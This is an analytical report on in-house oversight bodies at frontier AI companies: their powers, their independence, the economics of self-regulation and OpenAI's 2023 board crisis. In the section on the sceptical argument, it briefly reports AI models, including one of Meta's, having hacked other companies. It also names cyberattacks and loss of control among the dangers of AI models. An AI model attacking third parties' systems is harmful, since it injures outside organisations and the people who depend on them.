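# In-house oversight bodies at frontier AI companies: independence, track record and objections

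## What in-house oversight bodies are, and who has them

Frontier AI companies, like OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such companies have set up in-house oversight bodies to check how they build and release those models. Some of these bodies are committees of the board of directors. Others are groups of managers who review a model before launch, advisory councils, or research institutes. Anthropic has a trust that elects directors. In aviation or medicine, a public agency does much of this checking, which raises the question of how far a body that a company creates, staffs and pays can regulate that company in an agency's place.

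A regulator's work can be split into four jobs: setting rules, finding out what a firm is doing, deciding whether the firm may continue, and enforcing that decision if the firm resists. A statutory agency normally does all four. Enforcement supports the other three, because a firm that can ignore a decision has little reason to be frank with inspectors. In-house bodies tend to do one or two of these jobs.

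### The kinds of body

A committee of the board of directors comes closest to a regulator, since directors outrank the executives and can replace them. OpenAI has such a committee, the Safety and Security Committee. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI gave it, along with the full board, authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed. The committee also approves the framework that contains the launch criteria. It relies on others for information. Company leadership briefs it on safety evaluations, and it has regular contact with the safety and security teams.

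Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints people who can do the four jobs but does none of them itself. Its appointees now hold a majority of the board, as Yoshino and Lemos note in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026). The trust therefore influences any particular release only indirectly, through directors who may or may not step in.

Below the board, executives and staff in management review groups assess a model or project before it goes ahead. At Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, a forum called Launch Review approves model releases, according to Google's February progress report (Google, 2026). This approval comes before the public can use the model, but the reviewers presumably work for the same managers who want the launch.

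An advisory council gives opinions that the company is free to ignore. Google's AGI Futures Council is one example. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) The council's members are senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and they make recommendations to the board and management on AGI's long-term risks and opportunities. The council can't stop a project, though some of its members probably could in their other roles.

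Internal audit has a narrower role. An audit team tests whether the company's controls work and reports to the board, not to the managers who run the controls. It doesn't decide what to do about its findings. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) point out in *How to design an AI ethics board* that many directors work part-time and rely on what management tells them, so they need an independent ally inside the company. The companies that signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, promised teams of roughly this sort. Mint's *Sundar Pichai joins Trump, Zuckerberg, Musk to sign White House Super Intelligence* describes a team that checks the controls and a board committee that receives its reports. The deadline for forming the team is 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

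A research institute also investigates, but it mostly studies the technology and its effects, and much less often whether the company follows its own rules. Anthropic merged three of its research teams into the Anthropic Institute, led by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and promised that the institute would report candidly on what it learns.

Of these examples, only the OpenAI committee and Google's Launch Review forum make decisions about models, while the trust makes decisions about directors. The rest advise, test or study, which can be valuable, but a company can act against even excellent advice.

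In-house oversight bodies mostly lack the power to enforce their decisions. Even a board outside the company, with a contract that makes its rulings binding, cannot force the company to obey. Schuett and colleagues observe that the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract. Otherwise, the company is restrained only by what it would lose by ignoring the body. They note that the body may publish its decision and cause an outcry, its members may resign, employees may threaten to leave, and shareholders may press the company. These pressures can be strong, particularly where a company is short of talented staff, but they all depend on other people finding out and caring.

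Some companies also point to their legal form. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Anthropic is one, and Yoshino and Lemos describe the result as a legal duty to balance mission against profit. This duty gives directors who want to hold back a model a legal reason to do so, but it does not specify how much weight the public purpose gets. It is also not an oversight body, and does not by itself provide anyone to inspect the models or notice when directors have balanced the two badly.

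### Five questions about design

How strong an oversight body is depends largely on the details of its design, which Schuett and colleagues examined more systematically than most. They studied ethics boards, which they define as collective bodies intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. They asked how a board's design affects its ability to reduce risks from AI, above all threats to the lives of large numbers of people, and grouped the design choices under five questions.

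They list several responsibilities a board could have: advising the directors, overseeing releases and publications, supporting risk assessments, reviewing how the company manages risk, interpreting its ethics principles, or taking reports from whistleblowers. They consider the release decision one of the most important points at which to intervene. They also warn that an extra reviewer could make things worse, because other teams may come to rely on the board's work and assess risks less thoroughly, which is a serious problem if the board has time only for a sanity check.

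The second question is whether the board is external, meaning a separate legal entity with a contract, or internal, meaning made up of employees. An external board is more independent and can bind the company through the contract, but it takes longer to get information and to understand how the company works. An internal board has better access to information but much less protection, since senior management can disband it and members who argue for unwelcome measures may suffer for it. Schuett and colleagues think it would be very difficult, perhaps impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding.

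OpenAI's committee probably isn't a counterexample to this, because it belongs to the board of directors, and its power to delay a release comes from the directors' authority over management. A group of employees has no such authority, regardless of its charter.

The first appointments to an oversight board matter most. In 2019 Google announced an outside advisory council on AI and closed it a week later, partly because two of the appointments were controversial. For later appointments, Schuett and colleagues prefer that the board choose its own members, because a company that fills the vacancies can change the board's direction over time. Removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, and the member's position on a substantive question should never count as such a reason.

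The fourth question is how a board makes decisions, including its voting rules and whether its decisions are binding or advisory. A quorum or majority set too high makes a board less likely to act, and a board that can meet only when the company asks it to cannot respond to an emergency. In 2023 they knew of only one ethics board that could make binding decisions, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram. At Axon, which makes tasers, nine of the eleven members of the advisory ethics board resigned after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting them.

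Finally, a board needs money, information and access to outside experts. Funding varies widely. Axon paid its board members $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each meeting, while the Oversight Board had an annual budget of $20 million. A company that pays a board directly can use the money as leverage, so Schuett and colleagues favour indirect arrangements. Meta, for example, funds a trust several years in advance. Access to information is harder to protect. A company may withhold facts or bury them in long documents, sometimes without meaning to, so a board does best to cross-check several sources. Schuett and colleagues expect internal audit and outside assurance providers to be the most objective.

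Schuett and colleagues conclude that having a board is not sufficient, and that most of its value depends on whether its members are willing and able to pursue its mission. They say most ethics boards support or duplicate work that another part of the company already does, but they think the duplication is worthwhile as an extra layer of defence when the stakes are high. They reason from a handful of cases and do not measure whether any design reduced risk, so their preferences are informed judgement more than tested findings. Still, it seems hard to dispute their central claim that the same charter can produce quite different boards, depending on who sits on them.

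### Who has what in December 2026

Besides Launch Review and the AGI Futures Council, Google has two councils inside Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes the Responsibility and Safety Council as an internal group that reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles and advises the teams concerned. In March 2026 its co-chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility. The council also implements technical and policy safeguards, according to a December post by Google DeepMind (2025). The AGI Safety Council, led by the co-founder Shane Legg, analyses extreme risks from future systems and recommends safety measures, according to an April post by Google DeepMind (2025).

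Despite the number of these bodies, it is hard to find out who can stop a model. The governance section of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is one short paragraph about clearly allocated responsibilities and escalation procedures, and it names no body or decision-maker. A footnote elsewhere lets an unidentified "appropriate governance function" excuse a low-risk release, for instance to a few trusted testers, from the usual assessment of dangerous capabilities. A reviewer at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, objects in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that readers cannot learn who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google's February report answers part of the objection by naming Launch Review, but it does not describe the forum's membership or its procedure for disagreements.

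Google planned to move a responsibility team of roughly 90 people from DeepMind to Google's global affairs organisation in early September 2026, closer to its lobbying and public policy work, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Some inside the company worried that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models. Given King's title, the change may well affect the Responsibility and Safety Council too.

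Microsoft's AETHER Committee (the name stands for AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) advised the company's leadership as of 2023 and invited engineers into its working groups. Meta's Oversight Board has far more formal power, but over posts, not over the release of AI models. It has issued more than 200 decisions that bound Meta to leave content up or take it down, by the count of Yoshino and Lemos, who are themselves members. xAI has promised a board committee under the Accord. So have OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, with 31 January 2027 as the target for a first meeting on compliance; Microsoft is not among the signatories. (In December the White House listed SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, where xAI had stood in September.)

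More of the companies have written rules than have named who makes the decisions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists all six among the twelve developers with published safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's own account of which capabilities are dangerous and what safeguards they require. It covers the first of a regulator's four jobs on paper, but someone still has to do the other three.

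A dash in the table means that this report leaves the point open, though the company may well have made the information public. "Not public" appears only where a named source reports that the information is not public.

| Company | Body | Who appoints or leads it | Binding or advisory | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Committee of the board; Zico Kolter named chair in 2024 | Can delay a release | Its 2024 recommendations, through the company |
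| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees with one-year terms | Appoints a majority of directors | Governing agreement not public, according to Yoshino and Lemos |
| Anthropic | Anthropic Institute | Led by Jack Clark | Research only | Promises candid reports on the technology |
| Google DeepMind | Launch Review forum | — | Approves model releases | —; Google publishes model cards |
| Google DeepMind | Responsibility and Safety Council | Co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim and Helen King (March 2026) | Mainly advisory | — |
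| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety Council | Led by Shane Legg | Advisory | — |
| Google and Alphabet | AGI Futures Council | Senior managers and Alphabet directors | Advisory | — |
| Microsoft | AETHER Committee (as of 2023) | — | Advisory | — |
| Microsoft | Responsible AI office | — | — | — |
| Meta | Oversight Board | Trustees appointed by Meta formally appoint the members | Binding on individual posts, advisory on policy | Decisions and recommendations |
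| xAI | Board committee promised under the Accord | — | — | — |

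## Why a company might not restrain itself, and why it might

Few of these bodies can enforce a decision, so their influence depends largely on whether the company has its own reasons to follow their advice. Sceptics of self-regulation (rules that a company or industry sets, monitors and enforces on itself) expect the company to stop following the advice once it becomes expensive to follow.

### The sceptical argument

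A company has a financial reason to release a model. Training is very expensive, and the company earns the money back from customers, who won't pay for a model they can't use. Fortune (2025) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke of "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" on his company and said its safety work makes its position harder still.

If a model release goes badly, people outside the company bear most of the harm. Someone who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, for example, hurts the hospital and its patients. Small cases have already occurred. In August 2026, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Future of Life Institute, pointed to at least three occasions on which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies (Fortune, 2026). Victims can sue, but they have to prove their case, and the company can't pay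 more than it owns.

Competition also discourages delay, because a company that holds a model back for three months may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, and Blair Levin warned of a "race to the bottom" in a 2024 article for Brookings, a Washington research institute. They expected that, without enforceable standards for everyone, some companies would cut corners for profit and leave the rest of society to bear the consequences.

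The last premise is that the overseer depends on the company for appointment, pay and information. Even if nobody threatens to disband the oversight body, people who are paid by a company and like their colleagues will tend to find reasons why the next launch is acceptable.

If all this is right, an in-house body will work well on decisions where restraint costs the company little money but fail on the expensive ones, which matter most. This can happen even if everyone acts in good faith. An executive who sincerely worries about AI may still release a model because they believe a careful company should stay ahead of careless ones.

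### The defence

Defenders of self-regulation usually argue first that the people who trained a model know more about it than any official does and can test it months before the public hears of it. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, credits the economist Friedrich Hayek with the general point that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, and so write rules that are burdensome but ineffective.

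He gives an example from Anthropic's own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. When a company commits in advance to a fixed list of safety requirements, he writes, the ones that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. The 95% looks more like an illustration than a measurement. A company can then rewrite its framework much more easily than a legislature can rewrite a statute, but the same flexibility lets the company drop a requirement because it has become inconvenient.

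Companies can also act faster than legislatures, because a management committee can meet the next day. Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in four years AI models went from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A writer in City Journal, a conservative American policy magazine, thinks self-regulation offers the best prospect of sensible measures given the politics of AI. He cites a poll in which most Democrats and most Republicans didn't know which party had the better plan for AI.

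Knowledge and speed make a company able to restrain itself, but it also needs a motive. Defenders of in-house oversight argue that a bad accident could damage a company's reputation, drive away customers and staff, and bring lawsuits. These motives are real, and the dispute is mostly about how strong they are.

Reputation is a weaker incentive for restraint than it first looks, because companies in the same industry share it. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, observes that the whole industry often bears the costs of failing to self-regulate, not just the firm at fault. Each firm therefore has a reason to want the others to behave well, but less reason to do so itself. This problem is probably milder in frontier AI than in most industries, because there are only a few companies and each has a large stake in how the public sees the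 technology.

### An invented example

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how large those motives would have to be. Suppose a company has a model ready for release. Releasing it could cause an accident that would cost society $100bn, of which the company would pay $5bn through lawsuits and lost customers. Holding the model back would remove that risk entirely but cost the company $1bn.

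If delaying a release costs $1bn and an accident would do $100bn of harm, society should stop the release when the chance of an accident is above 1%, because the expected harm is then greater than the cost of delay. A company that counts only its own money, and would lose $5bn in an accident, stops only above 20%. Between 1% and 20%, the company profits from a release that makes society worse off.

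Suppose the chance is 10% and the company's oversight body votes to stop the release. Obeying would cost the company $1bn, while releasing would cost it $0.5bn on average. Overruling the body would therefore save the company $0.5bn on average, but everyone else would lose an average of $9.5bn. The body's decision holds only if overruling it would cost the company more than $0.5bn in other ways.

The loss from overruling the body is the legal, reputational, staffing and financial harm the company would suffer by ignoring or removing it. This loss protects the body's decision only if it exceeds *D* − *pL*, where *D* is the company's loss from delay and *L* is the company's own share of the harm from the accident.

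| Chance of accident | Expected harm to society | Expected cost to the company | Cost of overruling must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1bn | $0.05bn | $0.95bn |
| 5% | $5bn | $0.25bn | $0.75bn |
| 10% | $10bn | $0.5bn | $0.5bn |
| 20% | $20bn | $1bn | $0 |

The oversight body needs the most protection when the chance of an accident is low. At 20%, self-interest is enough to stop the company. At 1% or 5%, self-interest barely restrains it, and the body must rely almost entirely on what the company would lose by overruling it. This is a problem because much of the worry about advanced AI concerns small chances of enormous harm.

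Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose a rival would take another $2bn of business during the delay. Delay would then cost the company $3bn, so it would stop only if the chance of an accident were above 60%. Society's threshold would stay at 1%, since the $2bn only moves from one company to another. At a 10% chance of an accident, overruling the oversight body would have to cost the company more than $2.5bn to deter it.

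Secrecy also weakens deterrence. If outsiders have only a one-in-four chance of learning that the company overruled its oversight body, a $2bn penalty deters the company no more than a $0.5bn penalty it was sure to face.

The example leaves out a lot. Nobody knows the chance of an accident to within a few percentage points, and the oversight body may have to rely on the company's own estimate. Delay also deprives users of whatever good the model would have done, which raises society's threshold above 1%. Companies usually have options between releasing and stopping, such as adding safeguards or limiting access to a few customers. Stopping one release may remove little risk if a rival releases a similar model a month later. Executives have motives besides profit, and some would presumably refuse a 10% chance of disaster however profitable the release. Some harms, such as mass deaths, are hard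 to value in dollars.

Some of these omissions favour the body and others favour the company. I do not expect them to close a gap between 1% and 20%, though they could narrow it considerably.

### Compliance for show

An oversight body could also do harm, in a way the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec described in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). She pointed out that several areas of American law reduce a company's liability if it can show that it has an effective internal compliance programme. Courts can easily see whether a company has a code of conduct, a training course and a compliance officer, but they find it much harder to see whether any of these changes what employees do. A company can therefore reduce its liability, and gain some public respect, with a programme that is mostly for show. Krawiec found little evidence that internal compliance programmes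 reduced misconduct, and worried that the law was deterring too little of it while encouraging companies to spend money on structures that didn't work.

In the invented example, suppose a court treats the company leniently because it has an oversight body, so the company's share of the cost of an accident falls from $5bn to $3bn. The company would then stop only if the chance of an accident were above 33%, rather than 20%. If ignoring the body also had no consequences for the company, society would be safer without it.

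Krawiec wrote about ordinary corporate misconduct, and it is uncertain whether courts would give AI companies this sort of credit. Her argument is still a reason to look at what an oversight body has changed and to give little weight to the fact that it exists.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry offers a fairly direct test of whether firms in a voluntary programme behave better than firms outside it. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, started a programme called Responsible Care. A Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had leaked gas and killed thousands of people in 1984, and the public blamed the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

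The association required all its members, about 180 firms, to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified procedures but let firms choose their own pollution targets. Each firm assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a firm that persistently broke the rules, but at the time of the study it had never done so.

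King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated the normal emissions for a facility of a given size and type, and scored each facility by how far its actual emissions differed from that estimate.

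Firms were more likely to be members if they polluted more than others in their line of business, were larger or better known, or operated in dirtier parts of the industry. This doesn't show that the programme attracted bad actors, since most of these firms already belonged to the association when the programme began, and the study found no rush of dirty firms to join later. But it does mean that outsiders had no reason to be reassured by a firm's membership.

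In the main comparison of firms from 1990 to 1996, members also improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on King and Lenox's scale. The gap is small (about a ninth of the standard deviation in yearly improvement) but statistically significant. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the estimate was still negative but no longer significant. That test is weak because it relies only on firms that joined or left during the period. They therefore call the claim that members did worse "weakly supported", but are more confident that the programme did not speed up its members' progress.

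Emissions across the industry, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by roughly 11 percentage points among firms outside Responsible Care and by only about 2 among members. This difference is hard to interpret, but King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members improve by turning public attention towards them.

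King and Lenox point to opportunism to explain why the members didn't do better. A shared standard can make firms look alike when they would otherwise have responded to public pressure in visibly different ways, so a poor performer can hide among the good ones. Frontier AI companies are vulnerable to the same problem. All six companies discussed here have published safety frameworks, so having one no longer distinguishes a careful company from a careless one.

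This study has several limitations. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members, which would make them look dirtier by comparison. The statistical models explained only a small part of the variation between firms. Responsible Care was also an industry-wide programme, not a body inside one company. Finally, the study measured routine pollution because serious accidents were too rare to analyse usefully, whereas rare accidents are the main concern with AI.

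However, King and Lenox could do the study only because the law made factories report their emissions. They thought similar research would be almost impossible in many industries. Nobody has data of that quality on AI companies, so a failure like this one could go unnoticed for years.

Responsible Care later became stricter. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, called its mandatory compliance and auditing remarkable for a programme that may have started as a way to head off regulation. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King has since listed three things he thinks successful programmes have in common: pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation; impartial checks on compliance, often by third parties; and a forum where members can change the rules.

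### When self-regulation is more than symbolic

Evidence from another set of American factories is more encouraging, within limits. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. They found that facilities that had committed to regulate themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators kept them or their competitors under heavy surveillance.

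However, facilities that made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions were more likely to keep it. This can be reconciled with King and Lenox's conclusion that self-regulation probably needs sanctions. A firm that promises reform only to escape a penalty may do the minimum once the danger has passed, while a firm that promises freely and knows inspectors will keep visiting has both the will and a reason to keep its promise.

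Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through on self-regulation. It therefore worked worst where it was most needed, and Short and Toffel conclude that it cannot replace traditional enforcement. If their findings carry over to AI, an in-house body should work best in a company that already wants to be careful and that outsiders watch closely. Several American states now require AI companies to disclose safety information, but this is weaker oversight than the inspections factories face.

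### Where the main participants stand

Amodei has moved towards supporting stronger regulation. In late 2025 he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions (Rogelberg, 2025). Anthropic then backed laws that required companies to disclose their safety procedures and tests, but not laws that told them what to do. In his June 2026 essay, he explains that nobody in 2023 or 2024 knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed the important ones.

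He now thinks the risks are clear enough, largely because of what Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model showed about cyberattacks. He wants qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Governments would be able to block the release of a model that failed. He still sees a place for in-house oversight and argues that AI companies need more separation of powers than ordinary firms. He offers Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as one example and says the industry should look for mechanisms that go further.

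Critics suspect his motives. A Fudan University analysis examines the commercial interests behind the essay, and the Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* claims in its subtitle that his fears "conveniently crush his competition". Regulation could well help Anthropic, since a large company can afford compliance more easily than a small one. But it also follows from the sceptical argument that a company which wanted to be careful would ask for rules that bind its rivals, because such rules remove the penalty for delay. His proposal fits either motive, so it is better to judge it on its merits.

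Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, worries more about concentrated power. In an August 2026 essay he argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and Meta said it planned to open the weights of its Muse Spark 1.2 model so that anyone could download and modify it (Fortune, 2026). The following month he said that some labs were training more advanced models without releasing them, which he called "quite dangerous". He believes that safety comes from checks and balances, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*.

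This challenges the invented example, in which stopping a release removes the risk. A company that stops a release still has the model, and its managers may use it in private. An oversight body that controls only public releases would not prevent that. Yet Zuckerberg's remedy of sharing models leaves such a body with less to do, since a company cannot recall weights people have already downloaded. Aguirre, responding to the August essay, asked what made Meta think that it or anyone else could control such systems. Zuckerberg also has a commercial interest, because Meta uses its models to run Facebook and Instagram and so gives up less by sharing them than a company that makes its money by selling access.

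Wheeler still holds the view he took in 2024, as the title of his September 2026 article shows. *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* is about how to get AI labs to make decisions in the public interest.

Helen Toner was one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023. The next year, she and Tasha McCauley, another former director, argued in The Economist that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives, and that governments therefore need to regulate. Toner's account is one side of a bitter dispute at one company, but it is also rare testimony from someone who held formal power over a frontier AI company and tried to use it.

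## Who can overrule or dissolve the body

Toner and three fellow OpenAI directors used the strongest power an in-house body can have when they dismissed the chief executive. Four days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors were leaving the board. Almost all the employees had threatened to quit, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. No court had ruled against the directors, and nobody had rewritten OpenAI's bylaws.

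### Legal authority and practical power

A body has legal authority when a court would enforce the document that entitles it to act. A board of directors normally gets this authority from the company's charter and bylaws. A panel of outsiders may have a contract, while a team of employees usually has no such document.

Much of the practical power to make a decision last at a frontier AI company belongs to people with no formal role in governance. Researchers with rare skills can move to a rival within days. Investors can refuse to fund the next round, which matters a great deal to a company that spends more than it earns. A cloud provider controls the computers that train and run the models. None of them can vote to reverse a board's decision, but any of them may be able to make it too damaging to the company to keep. They can also use their influence to support a body that has no formal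 power.

OpenAI's board had plenty of legal authority in 2023. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit company beneath it to raise money. When announcing Sam Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit's board as the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". Most directors were independent of management and held no shares. The board could dismiss the chief executive without asking anyone, including Microsoft (Confino, 2023, *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*).

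Microsoft also had some legal rights over OpenAI. Among the documents in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, GeekWire found an internal company memo from June 2019 about Microsoft's first investment. The memo listed "Major Decisions", such as a merger, dissolution or change of structure, that needed approval from investors who had contributed a majority of the capital. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could veto any of these decisions. But it had no board seat and no right to choose the chief executive. In practice it had much more power than these rights gave it, because it was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing.

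### The dismissal and its reversal

The dismissal began with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, he confirmed that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Toner testified that the decision came from a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, not from a single event, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). Altman conceded there had been misunderstandings but told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board", as ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* recorded.

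On Thursday 16 November 2023 the directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would take over from Altman as interim chief executive. They told Altman at noon California time the next day and published the news immediately. The only reason they gave for removing him was that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft had learned of the plan from Murati 10 or 15 minutes before Altman did. Greg Brockman, whom the directors had removed as chairman, resigned within hours, as did OpenAI's head of research and a handful of other researchers.

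By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later confirmed that the company put the cost of absorbing OpenAI's staff at roughly $25bn, enough to match their pay and the shares they stood to lose. At the trial, Nadella acknowledged an offer of up to $29bn, according to Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*. On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team.

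By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter to the board, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They threatened to join Microsoft unless the three directors still holding out reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever, the fourth director, had changed sides and signed the letter. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*.

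Microsoft's offer made this threat much more believable. Employees who resign alone give up a salary and perhaps a fortune in shares, but they give up very little if they can all move together to a richer company on matching terms. The independent directors had no shares, which protected their judgement from the company's commercial interests, but it also meant that they did not share the large financial stake of the people whose support they needed.

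The signatories also claimed that the directors had told executives that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with its mission, according to the Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). A nonprofit that exists to make AGI benefit everyone might reasonably prefer no company to a reckless one. But the directors probably didn't have that option, because if they had held out, many of the same researchers would have continued similar work at Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and had no nonprofit board above it. Nadella made a similar point at the trial, saying that if OpenAI had collapsed, "It all just doesn't disappear", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

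On Tuesday Altman negotiated his return and texted Microsoft's executives about possible directors. Nadella objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Google and Amazon. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following March. In GeekWire's account of his testimony, Nadella said that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The board was legally free to do so, but by then the directors wanted a settlement that would keep the company together, and Microsoft could offer OpenAI's staff jobs if they didn't reach one. Musk's side chose the exhibits to support its case, so they may exaggerate Microsoft's part, but the messages themselves are fairly clear.

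Under the settlement OpenAI announced that night, Altman would return as chief executive, though not yet as a director. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora, was the only one of the four to stay, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. In a later message to staff, Altman and Taylor announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board, and Altman wrote that the company had lost no employees. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024 because it no longer considered the role necessary, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024).

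### What the outside review found

OpenAI's new board asked the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024, and parts of it support each side.

WilmerHale found that the directors acted within their "broad discretion" in dismissing Altman and that their public statement accurately described their reasons. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors acted in a hurry, without notifying important partners, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. They expected the dismissal to ease problems among the managers and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. According to OpenAI's summary, the cause was a loss of trust, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

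The review was less independent than a court's would have been. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back. The settlement Altman outlined to Microsoft had named Taylor to handle the investigation. OpenAI kept the full report private (OODA Loop, 2024). Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who is close to Musk, testified that this troubled her more than anything else about the episode, according to The Verge's trial coverage (Robertson, Lopatto and Field). A new board that wanted to keep Altman had an interest in a finding that safety was not the issue. Still, the summary includes points in the old directors' favour, and Toner's account also centres on trust.

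### Did the check fail, or did the directors misuse it?

On one reading, the board failed as a check on the company. The directors had clear legal authority and used it for a reason the reviewers accepted as genuine, but they lost almost at once to people with money at stake, without anyone having to show that they were wrong about Altman. If a board can't make its dismissal of a chief executive last, it may struggle to enforce any other decision that threatens the company's value.

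The other reading is that the directors had a workable power and used it badly. Murati had her own complaints about Altman, and the directors had picked her to replace him, yet she wanted him back. She testified that the board had not followed a process people could trust, and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Nadella called the handling of Altman's removal "amateur city" and said he never got a specific explanation beyond the public statement. Employees who heard only that Altman had been less than candid, with no examples, had little reason to risk their jobs and savings for the directors.

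There is a lot of truth in this second reading. The directors might have kept a third of the staff if they had offered evidence, a longer explanation and a successor who was ready to defend the decision, and that would have made the negotiation very different. But some of their mistakes are hard to separate from their weak position. If they had warned Microsoft and the senior staff a week ahead, they would have looked more competent, but Altman's allies would have had a week to organise, a risk that directors confident of surviving a fight could have taken.

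OpenAI's directors lost their seats when their decision was reversed, whereas a public regulator can survive a mistake of this kind. An aviation authority that grounds an aircraft on thin evidence may lose in court and have to apologise, but the airline's pilots can't replace the authority by threatening to work elsewhere.

The crisis is weaker evidence of how a board would fare in a dispute over a dangerous model. If the directors had dismissed Altman for hiding test results that alarmed OpenAI's researchers, many of them might have sided with the board. But evidence about AI risk is often ambiguous, and people with valuable shares may be hard to convince.

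OpenAI's nonprofit still has its legal authority after a restructuring in 2025. Its board controls both the nonprofit and the for-profit company, Taylor testified, according to California Insider. Altman is one of the board's eight directors. The nonprofit owns 26% of the company and Microsoft owns 27%. The board has the final vote, but it cannot stop employees from leaving together if they dislike the result.

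### Google and DeepMind

When Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014, DeepMind's founders secured a promise of an ethics board to oversee how Google used their technology. Google never announced who sat on the board or what it had decided. The board may have done useful work in private, but the promise was part of a deal between a buyer and a seller, so outsiders could not enforce it or tell whether Google had kept it.

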